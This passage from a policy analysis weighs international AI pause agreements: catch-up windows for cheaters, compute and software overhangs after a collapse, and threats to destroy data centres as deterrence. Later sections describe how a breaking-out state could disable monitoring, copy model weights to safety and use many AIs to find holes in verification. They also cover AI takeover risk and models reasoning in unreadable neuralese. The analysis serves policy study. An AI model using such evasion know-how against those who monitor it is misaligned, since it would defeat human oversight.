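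If the follower had as much compute as the leader and absorbed nothing, it would catch up in 4.4 months, because it would be repeating the leader's last six months of work with more chips than the leader had at the time. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which neither country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months, so an agreement could at least begin. Technology that lowers the cost of monitoring would only prolong an agreement between unequal rivals, but it could determine whether close rivals sign one at all.

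China is probably closer to the main example than to this one. A follower would need about half of the leader's compute to stay six months behind through its own research alone. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. One site is weak evidence about a whole country, but it is consistent with China depending heavily on American knowledge. If China built up its own chip industry during a long pause, the window would shrink faster than Gan's main example implies.

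When the two countries have equal capability, a cheater takes the lead on its first day. Catch-up time is then no use as a measure, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive and how long a cheater would need to gain it. Suppose a decisive lead is as much progress as a country would make in Δ months at full speed from the start of the pause. If research speed grows at rate γ, a country that starts cheating d months into the pause needs

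(1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1)e^(−γd)]

months to get that far. At the start of the pause this equals Δ, and it falls as compute grows. If twelve months of progress would be decisive, the pause is supportable until month 12.4. If nine months would be enough, it is supportable until month 5.7, and if six months would be enough, never.

Plan A would put the United States and China in roughly this position, since both would share their research and work under the same ceiling. The plan is meant to hold AI at the level of top human experts for about five years, far beyond any of these dates.

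The leader might also be the one to cheat. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower would always have twelve months to respond to a breakout by the leader. But the leader's compute also grows during the pause. If twelve months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive lead, the follower's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's, and the last supportable date is again month 12.4.

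The two countries may also have unequal prospects if the agreement fails. Gan assumes that each would get an equal share of control after a race. If the leader could expect 55%, the follower would have less to lose by ending the pause, and the last date would move earlier, to month 10.8. At 60%, it would move to month 2.9. A large lead may therefore give the follower less reason to cooperate, even though it gives the leader more time to respond.

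### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and says that no evidence guided the values placed on survival and control. In the main example, sole control of advanced AI is worth four times as much as survival without it. Raising that ratio to eight would make the critical window 8.9 months and the last supportable date about month 11. The cost of monitoring is just as uncertain, and doubling it rules out the agreement. The finding that the window shrinks is much more robust, because it requires only that a cheater's compute keeps growing.

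Even a supportable pause might not hold. If each country expects the other to cheat, both do better by racing, however much monitoring they have. Gan's dates therefore show when a pause could work if the two sides trusted each other enough to try it.

The game also leaves out false alarms, and its price of monitoring does not include the secrets inspectors might learn. It treats each review of the agreement separately, but Gan thinks repeated renewals could make cooperation easier because each country would have more future cooperation to lose.

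More fundamentally, overtaking the leader may not be decisive. In Gan's simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and goes unnoticed for all 36 months, it overtakes the leader's frozen position, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. The follower's breakout would matter only if it used its temporary lead to do something lasting, such as disabling the leader's data centres. Otherwise, the leader has much more time than the catch-up formula suggests, and cheating by the leader is the greater danger.

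Gan's agreement game also puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40%, which is lower than in the scenario behind it. The AI Futures Project, in a worked example with illustrative numbers, put the risk at 75% for development at full speed, and Gan's simulation raises that to 80% by adding a racing follower. At 80%, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would then not be believable, so no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. With the game's other inputs unchanged, this happens once the risk in a race exceeds 53%.

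Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so in Gan's simulation the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, however, too little time is left to respond. Under the risks assumed in the scenario, the threat can therefore support the pause for little more than four months, and the countries would have to get through the first six without a credible threat. They might manage this if both feared the technology enough not to want to cheat, as in a stag hunt.

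If the risk from full-speed development were lower, at 25%, the threat to restart would be believable from the first day. But the agreement would still fail, because pausing would be worth so much less that the countries would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. If monitoring cost half as much, they would keep paying until month 5.3.

In the same simulations, a pause that both countries obey is much safer than an open race. The chance of catastrophe falls from 80% in a race to 27% with a 12-month pause and 7% with a 24-month pause. For these figures, Gan assumes that the first country to reach the final milestone also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by building defences. If it doesn't, the chance of catastrophe is 79% with a 24-month pause and 99% in a race. The longer pauses reduce the risk most, but they also shrink the response window most.

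The assumption that most exaggerates the danger is probably that a cheater can secretly run its whole national programme at full speed. If inspectors had counted most of the chips, it could secretly run only a small part of the programme. If it could hide 1% of its compute, its research would be a tenth as fast, and compute would have to grow for another 40 months to make up the difference. In the main example, the last supportable date would move from month 18.9 to almost month 59, close to the end of Plan A's five-year halt. If inspectors also tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden project's compute wouldn't grow, and its catch-up time would stop falling.

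A government could still break out openly with its declared data centres, which would have kept growing during the pause. Inspectors would notice at once, so detection would not use up any of the other side's time to respond. But after five years of growth at Gan's rate, a follower using all its compute would catch up in only about a month, so the leader would have to restart within that month to stay ahead.

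## Would the race be faster and more dangerous after a pause ended or collapsed?

If chip factories keep running during a pause, there is less time to respond to anyone who cheats. Developers will also have far more computing power when the limits end, by agreement or not, than they had when they stopped.

### Unused chips and unused methods

In an earlier report on how quickly AI might take off, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined effective compute as the amount of physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If software improves tenfold in five years, one operation at the end is worth ten at the start.

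During a pause, either factor can grow without anyone putting the gains to use. A software overhang, meaning a surplus of published methods that nobody is allowed to use yet, can build up alongside the compute overhang. Under Plan A, the Consortium of governments running the deal would decide which published algorithms were too dangerous to use. A company that broke the rules could adopt all the banned methods almost immediately. If the world had ten times as many chips as before, and the banned methods got five times as much out of each chip, effective compute would be 50 times higher.

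Some methods also become more useful as training runs get larger. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design makes a training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but one of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A method that looked unimportant in small experiments during a pause might therefore prove powerful on the chips that had accumulated by the time it ended.

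### The argument in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had argued a month earlier that building advanced AI sooner might make progress more gradual, because there would be less of a compute overhang. Critics of the letter extended this argument to oppose a pause, saying that chips would keep improving and developers would leap ahead as soon as the pause ended. Supporters replied that companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, and that a pause could also limit chips.

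The speed-up that critics worried about would have been fairly small after a six-month pause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute at about 2.2 times a year, which is 48% in six months. Even if research sped up in proportion to compute, it would have been about one and a half times as fast after the pause. The critics' argument is much stronger against a ten-year pause.

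### From a year to a day

Plan A would hold software just short of an intelligence explosion while compute kept growing for a decade. Tom Davidson calculated the effect in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published in July 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then building huge wooden structures to study it.

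Davidson quotes the growth rates from the AI Futures Project's own supplement to the plan. Compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (about fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. After three years at 0.7, compute has grown by 2.1 orders of magnitude, or 126-fold, by the start of 2033. Another year at 0.7 and six at 0.2 add 1.9 orders of magnitude, or 79-fold, by 2040. Davidson rounds each increase to 100-fold, for a total of 10,000-fold.

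He also uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases would therefore make it about 25 times faster, and four would make it about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040, after four.

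The arithmetic is right, but the result for 2040 depends heavily on the growth rate after 2033. If that rate were 0.1 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.2, the explosion would be about 240 times faster. At 0.3, it would be about 1,600 times faster.

The fivefold estimate matters even more. Gan's model of the response window assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so a tenfold increase in compute would speed up research only 3.2 times. The table keeps Davidson's rounded compute figures and changes only this assumption.

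| Speed-up from each tenfold increase in compute | Length of a one-year explosion after a collapse in 2033 | After a collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3.2 times | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 2 times | 3 months | 3 weeks |

Even the slowest of these would leave very little time to test one system before building the next. The explosion may be dramatic even without the speed-up Davidson describes. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

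But some work can't go faster however many chips there are. A commenter under the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that researchers can't learn from a week-long experiment until the week is over. If such waiting made up 10% of a year-long explosion, it would still take 37 days with more chips. The whole explosion would then take about 50 days after a collapse in 2033 and 37 days after one in 2040, so the chips added after 2033 would make little difference. AI systems might find ways to avoid many of these waits, but a one-day explosion would require avoiding nearly all of them immediately.

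Compute may also grow more slowly than Plan A assumes. Epoch AI estimates that making a computing project ten times larger adds about a year to its construction. If compute grew by a factor of 2.2 each year, it would be about 11 times larger after three years, and the explosion would be about five times faster instead of 25 times. Plan A assumes faster growth because AI and robots would be building the factories. Without that boom, the overhang would be smaller, but there would also be less of the prosperity that is supposed to keep the deal popular.

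### How dangerous was the race already?

How much an overhang matters depends on what would have happened without the pause. Forethought gives two extreme cases. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. But if the risk is 10% because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, a large stock of chips could cause one.

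We can turn this into a threshold. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe in a race today, *b* the chance in a race after a pause has collapsed, and *s* the chance if the pause lasts as planned. The pause is safer than racing if its chance of collapse is below

(*a* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*).

Suppose a race today carries an 80% risk, a later one would carry 95%, and a completed pause 10%. A pause is then worth trying if its chance of collapse is below 82%. If the risks are instead 10% for a race today, 50% for a later one and 5% for a completed pause, the chance of collapse must be below 11%. People who disagree about the danger of today's race can therefore agree about everything in Davidson's calculation and still disagree about whether to try a pause.

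A common objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion makes the overhang look worse. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the objection that AI research needs compute for experiments, so automating the researchers might not speed up progress for long without more chips. If that is true, an open race is less likely to lead to an intelligence explosion in 2030, but a pause during which the number of chips grows 100-fold would remove part of the obstacle.

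Some sceptics don't expect an explosion. On their view, an overhang would do little harm, but a pause would also have little purpose. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from different expectations about speed. Many people who aren't very worried expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world.

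An open race also creates an overhang if the explosion is further away than its forecasters think. Another commenter under *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that today's language models are close to setting off an explosion, because they are slow to learn new skills in depth. But these models are funding an enormous build-up of chips, which will already exist if somebody finds a better method. A pause on software would then not be the main cause of the overhang, and only a limit on chips would prevent it.

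The latest forecasts, however, strengthen the case for trying a pause. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that they now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. The project's Plan A scenario has the deal signed in 2029. If the forecasts are right, waiting carries more risk than the scenario assumed, and a pause is worth trying even with a fairly high chance of collapse. But it would also have to start much sooner, and *Additional research for Plan A* warns that hidden projects are far more worrying if a deal begins when an intelligence explosion is already well under way.

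A race after Plan A would probably have more competitors, and they would be more evenly matched. Davidson reports that the United States had 80% of the world's compute before the deal, China 8% and other countries 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%. The American compute advantage over China falls from ten to one to less than two to one, and everyone has the same published algorithms. In most of the race models described earlier, more competitors and closer rivals make disaster more likely.

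Davidson also fears that China would win such a race and that a single dictator would end up ruling the world. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI taking over by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship. American officials may weigh these risks differently, and the changes that alarm them would be among China's best reasons to sign.

### Limit the chips or the software?

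Davidson's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement then collapsed, there would be less unused compute, so the parties would have more time to react. They could also stop again more easily if something went wrong.

He thinks the main drawback is safety. Developers with plenty of chips can run very large models that reason in words people can read, but a shortage gives them more reason to use smaller models that reason in neuralese, internal signals that people can't read directly. Davidson replies that researchers will have to learn to control such systems eventually. He suggests they start with weaker AI that is easier to control and use it to help develop the systems that are harder to control.

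Software progress would also help hidden projects, which is the AI Futures Project's main reason for holding back algorithms instead of chips. Forethought suggests keeping new methods more secure, choosing methods that work only at a large scale, and tailoring software to particular chips so that it runs badly on others. These measures might stop a project with a few thousand chips, but they would do less against a government that had hidden several hundred thousand or could use AI to adapt the software.

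A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter adds that software is less predictable. Somebody might discover a system that learns from far less data, and the two governments would then have to argue over which research was acceptable, which they don't have to do when counting chips.

On the other hand, limiting chips may slow software too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. In the model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, and the length of these tasks grows in proportion to the growth of compute. A cap on chips would then slow AI without anyone having to restrict algorithmic research. But the model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If AI systems could keep improving themselves on a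 fixed number of chips, a cap would leave the greatest danger in place.

The AI Futures Project has partly accepted the criticism. In *Additional research for Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, said that a version that mainly limits compute would be easier to enforce.

But the project also has a political reason for letting compute grow. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that the plan doesn't recommend a complete shutdown because one would probably be unstable unless people saw progress and got some of the benefits. A ban on new chips would have some of the same weakness. It would also lock in America's ten-to-one advantage, which might make it popular in Washington but would give China little reason to sign. German leaders faced a similar choice in 1912 and turned down Churchill's proposal for a naval holiday.

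Davidson's strongest argument for limiting chips first is that this choice is easier to reverse. The parties can build more chips later if they find that the new software is hard to control, whereas if they build the chips first and then find that they can't verify the agreement, they would have to destroy very expensive data centres and factories. He therefore leans towards limiting chips first, though he isn't sure which approach is safer and suspects the AI Futures Project isn't either.

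This argument is convincing about chips, but algorithms are even harder to get rid of. If researchers publish a method that makes dangerous AI cheap, no government can take it back. A pause that limited both chips and algorithms would keep more options open for a while. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit both, but it would also give up much of the growth that Plan A promises.

### Writing the exit into the agreement

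Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that destroying the new data centres after a collapse was meant to return everyone to roughly where they were before the deal. Even if that worked, the parties would keep their published algorithms and everything their researchers had learned. So they would still do better to agree on how the pause should end and to slow the build-up of chips in the meantime.

A notice period gives other countries time to prepare. The naval treaties required two years' notice and the 1963 test ban three months. In an AI agreement, however, a long notice period could make things worse. At Plan A's early growth rate, compute would increase about 25-fold during two years' notice, and on the fivefold estimate, any later explosion would be more than nine times faster than if the party had left immediately. Once a party gives notice, therefore, no new chips should go into service,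 and inspectors should stay until the notice period ends.

Political scientists who study treaties often see flexibility as a kind of insurance. Barbara Koremenos has found that governments tend to prefer limited terms and planned renegotiation when they don't know how an agreement will turn out. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Writing about trade in 2001, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that using an escape clause should carry some penalty, because otherwise governments would use it constantly. With no escape clause at all, a government under heavy pressure at home might abandon the whole agreement.

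Escape clauses work well for trade because a government can remove a temporary tariff when the emergency is over. But a government given a temporary exemption from an AI pause would keep what it learned after the exemption ended. An escape clause for AI would be safer if it covered only activities that leave no lasting lead. For example, a country under cyberattack might be allowed to use more chips to run existing models for its defence, under the watch of the other side's inspectors, but not to train a better model.

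If the parties end the pause together, they can restart in stages. Suppose that compute grew 100-fold during the pause. If developers could use only 1% of it to improve AI, they would have as much for that work as they could use before the pause. An intelligence explosion would be about five times faster at 10% than at 1%, and about 25 times faster at 100%. The parties could wait to raise the share until they had tested the systems built at the previous level. This assumes that inspectors can still see how developers use their chips, so it would not slow a party that had left the agreement.

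Developers could start practising before any treaty exists. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and move some compute from capability research to serving customers and safety research. They estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. Their example company uses 64% of its compute for capability research before the cap. If the cap suddenly ended, the company could more than quadruple the compute for this research almost overnight, so a cap like this should also end gradually.

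Slower chip production would make every kind of exit safer. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A would use tradable compute permits to limit growth to one doubling a year. If compute itself doubled every year for ten years, it would grow about a thousandfold, and by the fivefold estimate, an explosion would be nearly 130 times faster. If compute doubled every two years, it would grow 32-fold, and the explosion would be about 11 times faster. Governments could agree to slower production at the start, before companies had built factories they would fight to keep open.

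### Who decides when to resume?

The hardest part of ending a pause is deciding when it is safe to continue. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends setting clear risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, and letting both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause. An international agreement would need similar thresholds for resuming development. If the parties waited until the end of the pause to choose them, each would know which thresholds favoured its own companies. But nobody yet knows what evidence would show that a superhuman AI was safe, so any test they wrote in advance might be too easy or impossible to pass.

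Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved the problem of controlling AI, but it doesn't specify how the governments would decide whether the problem had been solved. The blogger 1a3orn made a broader version of this criticism in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, to which the AI Futures Project replied. 1a3orn wrote that Plan A has a lot of detail about monitoring and destroying chips, but almost none about how countries would settle a disagreement before resorting to destroying them.

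In one of the plan's examples, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other, and China eventually agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. 1a3orn objects that an agreement is supposed to replace this sort of contest with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. The plan may have deliberately left out such a procedure, because Beijing would probably reject one that Washington would accept. If only the two countries vote, they can deadlock, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

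The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to include and thought it had chosen well. It would welcome a better proposal, but believes that open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise. 1a3orn answered that the lack of structure would make governments reluctant to sign.

1a3orn is probably right about that, and the problem would be most serious at the end of a pause. A disagreement in 2031 about one training method might lead to a narrow ban, but a disagreement in 2038 about whether to resume could end the whole agreement when the overhang was near its largest. The country that expected to do better in a race could use the threat of a race to get its way.

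Even if the parties couldn't agree on a judge, they could agree in advance on what happens if they can't decide. If the limits expired unless both countries renewed them, either could end the pause by refusing to vote. If the limits stayed until both agreed to raise them, either could keep them in place indefinitely, and the other might leave the agreement. A compromise would be to keep the limits for a fixed time after a deadlock, perhaps a year, with no chips added in that time, and then allow one small step that inspectors could monitor. The country that wanted to resume development would have less reason to leave, and the more worried country would have another year to find evidence of danger.

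## Would threats to destroy data centres hold a pause together or provoke an attack?

If one country resumes full-speed development during a pause, its rival needs a way to stop it. Sanctions take months, and joining the race creates the danger that both sides signed the pause to avoid. Two proposals rely instead on the fact that frontier AI runs in large data centres that are easy to damage. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating AI, with or without a treaty. Under mutually assured compute destruction, which is part of Plan A, the parties deliberately put their data centres where the other side can destroy them.

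### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published the malfunction proposal in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) compares it to nuclear mutually assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under the proposal, a state holds back from seeking sole dominance because it expects its rivals to wreck the project first, perhaps by hacking a training run or bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought this could be stable if governments told each other how they would escalate, built data centres far from cities and let rivals see inside them.

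If threats to destroy data centres worked, they would hold AI below a dangerous level without anyone signing a pause agreement. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reduces the argument to three steps. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. China therefore sabotages the American project or threatens to. The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. If each step is 70% likely once the previous one has happened, there is only a 34% chance that all three happen.

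1a3orn doubts that China will feel so threatened. China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and may not see an American lead of perhaps eight months in AI as the end of its power. The AI Futures Project conceded that if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, it would have much less reason to want a deal. China would then also have less reason to risk a war by sabotaging American data centres.

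A strike might not delay AI development for long either. Suppose an attacker destroyed 90% of a country's AI chips but left the chip factories alone. If the country's stock had been growing 2.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for OpenAI, new deliveries would restore the old total in about ten months. Meanwhile, the government could move the surviving chips from serving customers to research. If half of all chips had been used for research before the strike, the surviving 10% would immediately provide a fifth of the former research compute. A longer delay would require repeated bombing or attacks on the factories, many of which are in Taiwan, and either would make a wider war more likely.

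In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways the race to AGI might lead to a preventive war. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and thought a state was more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If they are right, the malfunction proposal may misjudge which country is more likely to attack. A cheater that secretly pulled ahead during a pause might bomb its rival's data centres to keep the rival from catching up.

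RAND later published the work as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The danger of war is greater if leaders believe that AI will be extremely powerful, so Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, asked in *Import AI 430* whether people who advise governments should inform leaders thoroughly or say little. But leaders who don't believe AI will be that powerful have little reason to agree to a pause, so the belief that makes an agreement possible also makes an attack more likely if the agreement fails.

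Leaders who don't know what AGI will do might be more tempted to take preventive action, or they might be less willing to run great risks over a danger they can't measure, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary reposted by an Argentine university.

Some American strategists want the government to prepare for strikes anyway. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, urged Washington to study how it might stop China from reaching AGI first, including by espionage, cyberattacks and bombing Chinese data centres. Stokes called military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Even a contingency plan for strikes gives Chinese officials a reason to bury their data centres.

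### Data centres as hostages

Plan A is meant to make destroying data centres less bloody by arranging it in advance, as Kokotajlo explained in his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could send troops to seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects the staff to wreck the chips before the troops could take them. Nobody would have to fire missiles at buildings outside Washington, an attack that could easily start a world war.

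The chips would also need a regular coded message from the rival country to keep running. If China stopped sending the codes, the American chips would stop working, and if the United States stopped, the Chinese chips would. Some of the people Kokotajlo consulted thought politicians would never trust such a device, and others thought the United States would never build its data centres in Mongolia, so he proposes both methods.

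Canadians might not want to host the data centres of a hostile power, especially ones that foreign troops might storm. Kokotajlo proposes finding another country that is willing. The host could ask for money, part ownership and access to the research, and would gain power over the chips because they were on its soil.

Only compute built after the deal would be at risk, because each country would keep roughly its pre-deal amount in storage, safe from destruction. But Forethought points out that chip factories and robots would have to be exposed too, because a cheater could otherwise use them to replace its lost data centres quickly. Plan A would confine these factories and robots to special economic zones that the rival could easily destroy. Davidson writes that by the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

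### Hours or days

A threat to destroy data centres is useless if the breakout would be over before the strike. On Davidson's estimates, an intelligence explosion would take about 15 days if the pause collapsed in 2033 and 14 hours if it collapsed in 2040. Suppose it takes three days to notice a breakout, decide what to do and destroy the data centres. The strike would then come a fifth of the way through the 2033 explosion, but more than two days after the 2040 one had finished. If each tenfold increase in compute only doubles the speed of research, the 2040 explosion would take about three weeks, and the strike would come a seventh of the way through.

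The cheater can gain an advantage without finishing its intelligence explosion, though. Forethought describes a plan in which the cheater disables the monitoring, starts an intelligence explosion and continually copies the new algorithms and model weights to a safe place. The cheater also prepares to defend its own data centres and to destroy its rival's as soon as anyone notices. Even if it then loses every exposed chip, it starts the next race well ahead.

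Plan A proposes publishing research activity as it happens. Kokotajlo contrasts this with monthly audits, which would leave a company free to do as it liked between visits. Rival companies would also be better than auditors at spotting dangerous training disguised as safety research. This is convincing as long as the published logs are genuine. Davidson worries that a country could use millions of expert-level AIs to find holes in the monitoring system. He suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, but admits that the people who strengthen the monitoring have to look for the same holes.

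Destruction also has to be quick, because a cheater might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism on its chips and have troops ready to fly to its data centres. Davidson would therefore keep each country's forces away from its own data centres and the surrounding region. Mongolia suits this because it lies between Russia and China, so American troops could not reach it without crossing one of them. But that location would leave China free to seize the data centres even if nobody had cheated.

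### Would the victim carry out the threat?

Davidson worries most about whether a country would decide to carry out the threat. If the United States breaks out of the pause and China notices in time, China could destroy the American data centres, but it can expect to lose its own in return, which would immediately hurt its citizens and companies. If it races instead, it keeps its data centres for now and has some chance of winning. He expects the pressure against destruction to be far stronger than the lobbying Nvidia used to persuade the US government to lift export controls on its chips.

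Nuclear deterrence gives little reason to expect that threats to destroy data centres would hold a pause together. The United States doesn't launch nuclear weapons at Russia because Russia would launch its own in return. By the same logic, China would refrain from destroying American data centres because the United States would destroy China's. But that fear of retaliation would also protect the data centres of a country that cheats. Plan A requires a country to strike first, in response to a violation that has not yet destroyed anything.

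A closer comparison is the American promise during the Cold War to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union overran Western Europe with conventional forces. Keeping the promise would have exposed American cities to attack, and European governments often doubted that an American president would keep it. The United States stationed hundreds of thousands of troops in Europe partly to make the promise more believable. A promise to wreck one's own economy over a disputed training run might be just as hard to believe.

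The shares of the world's compute make the problem worse for China. Forethought compares each side's share in 2040, with everything running, with its share of the stored compute that would survive:

| | Share in 2040 | Share after destruction |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Other countries | 45% | 12% |

Destroying the data centres would restore America's old ten-to-one advantage. China would therefore be in a much worse position in the next race if it punished an American breakout this way, while the United States would more than double its share by punishing a Chinese breakout. The threat should deter Beijing more than it deters Washington, but it might also make Beijing suspect that Washington would welcome an excuse to carry it out.

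But destruction would also return total compute to its pre-deal level. On Davidson's figures, the American project would then again need about a year to complete an intelligence explosion, instead of a few hours. That would give China time to negotiate, sabotage the project or threaten war. If Chinese leaders thought that nobody could control the resulting AI, they would value the extra time even if China had only a tenth of America's compute.

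Suppose the victim would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, whether an AI takeover or conquest by the cheater, and 5 points by destroying the data centres. It should destroy them if doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points. If the loss from destroying them has grown to 30 points because AI runs most of the economy, the chance has to fall by more than 30 percentage points. Kokotajlo agrees that this loss would start out significant and keep rising. The threat would then become less believable in the same years that the overhang made a breakout faster.

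He considers the severe consequences of destroying data centres an advantage, because governments would otherwise do it in disputes over tariffs. Instead, they would do it only to stop something they feared more than those consequences, and would settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. The riskier a project looked to other countries, the less likely it would be to go ahead.

A threat can also deter cheating without being certain to be carried out. If a cheater would gain 1 point from an unpunished breakout and lose 3 if its data centres were destroyed, it would expect to gain from cheating only if it thought the chance of punishment was below 25%. If it could save its algorithms and model weights, and so lose only 1 point, it would have to think the chance was at least 50% to be deterred.

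In an 80,000 Hours interview, Luisa Rodriguez put Davidson's objection to Kokotajlo, who accepted that the threat might fail. He imagined that a new American president strongly favours AI, and that companies have made some real progress on safety and believe they can now build superintelligence. Other governments are doubtful but not terrified, and are "too chicken to blow up the data centres". The United States goes ahead, and everyone else hopes for the best. Kokotajlo still preferred this to the present course, because the world would have had several more years to study the danger. He added that other countries would have acted if they had expected the United States to conquer them or thought catastrophe likely.

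The last part of his reply is too optimistic. A government's inaction would not show that the risk was small, because a government may also fail to act when its ministers disagree, when the evidence is technical and disputed, or when the economic losses would come before the next election and the catastrophe might not.

### A third power

Deterrence is fairly simple with two countries, because each can threaten to destroy the other's data centres. In Davidson's example, Europe also reaches the frontier, with some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China. Neither country could stop a European breakout alone, so the United States would have to trust its main rival to destroy the data centres it couldn't reach. China and Europe could also break out together, and the United States could then destroy only part of their compute.

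One remedy is to put every data centre within reach of every major power. But each additional power is another government that might carry out the threat by mistake or for its own purposes. If each had a 1% chance a year of doing so, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be 18% with two powers and 63% with ten. Requiring several governments to agree would reduce that danger but slow the response. Kokotajlo expects difficult negotiations over who gets to destroy what, and thinks they could fail, because the major powers would insist on having the ability and nobody would want North Korea to have it.

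### False alarms and ordinary wars

An intelligence explosion would give no signal as clear as a missile launch. 1a3orn compares this to a world where the only warning of a nuclear attack is a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that one may have begun. A government might wait too long for experts to agree, or act on the first alarm and destroy two economies over a harmless experiment.

A government might also destroy data centres for reasons unrelated to AI. 1a3orn suggests that China could decide that its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, and cripple both economies to come out ahead. Given the compute shares in the table, American leaders would face a similar temptation. Chinese leaders might also worry that an unstable American president would carry out the threat on impulse. Before signing, each government would have to weigh an uncertain danger from AI against the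 certainty of giving its greatest rival a new power. Kokotajlo argues that destruction would be too expensive to misuse, but this assumes that it would cost both sides about the same, or at least that neither expected to gain from it.

Data centres are already targets in wars unrelated to stopping AI. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex that October, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes such attacks as a new front in war. Once Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centres, the prospect of retaliation in kind did not stop Ukraine from attacking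 Russian ones.

A crisis over Taiwan could therefore put the data centres in danger even if both sides had kept the pause. Kokotajlo lists a war over Taiwan among the ways the deal might break down. He hopes that destroying the chips would be an alternative to a world war, since leaders could do something drastic without killing many people. That might work if both sides stopped there. But they would have destroyed the investments that had given them a reason to be careful, and neither could make the same threat again.

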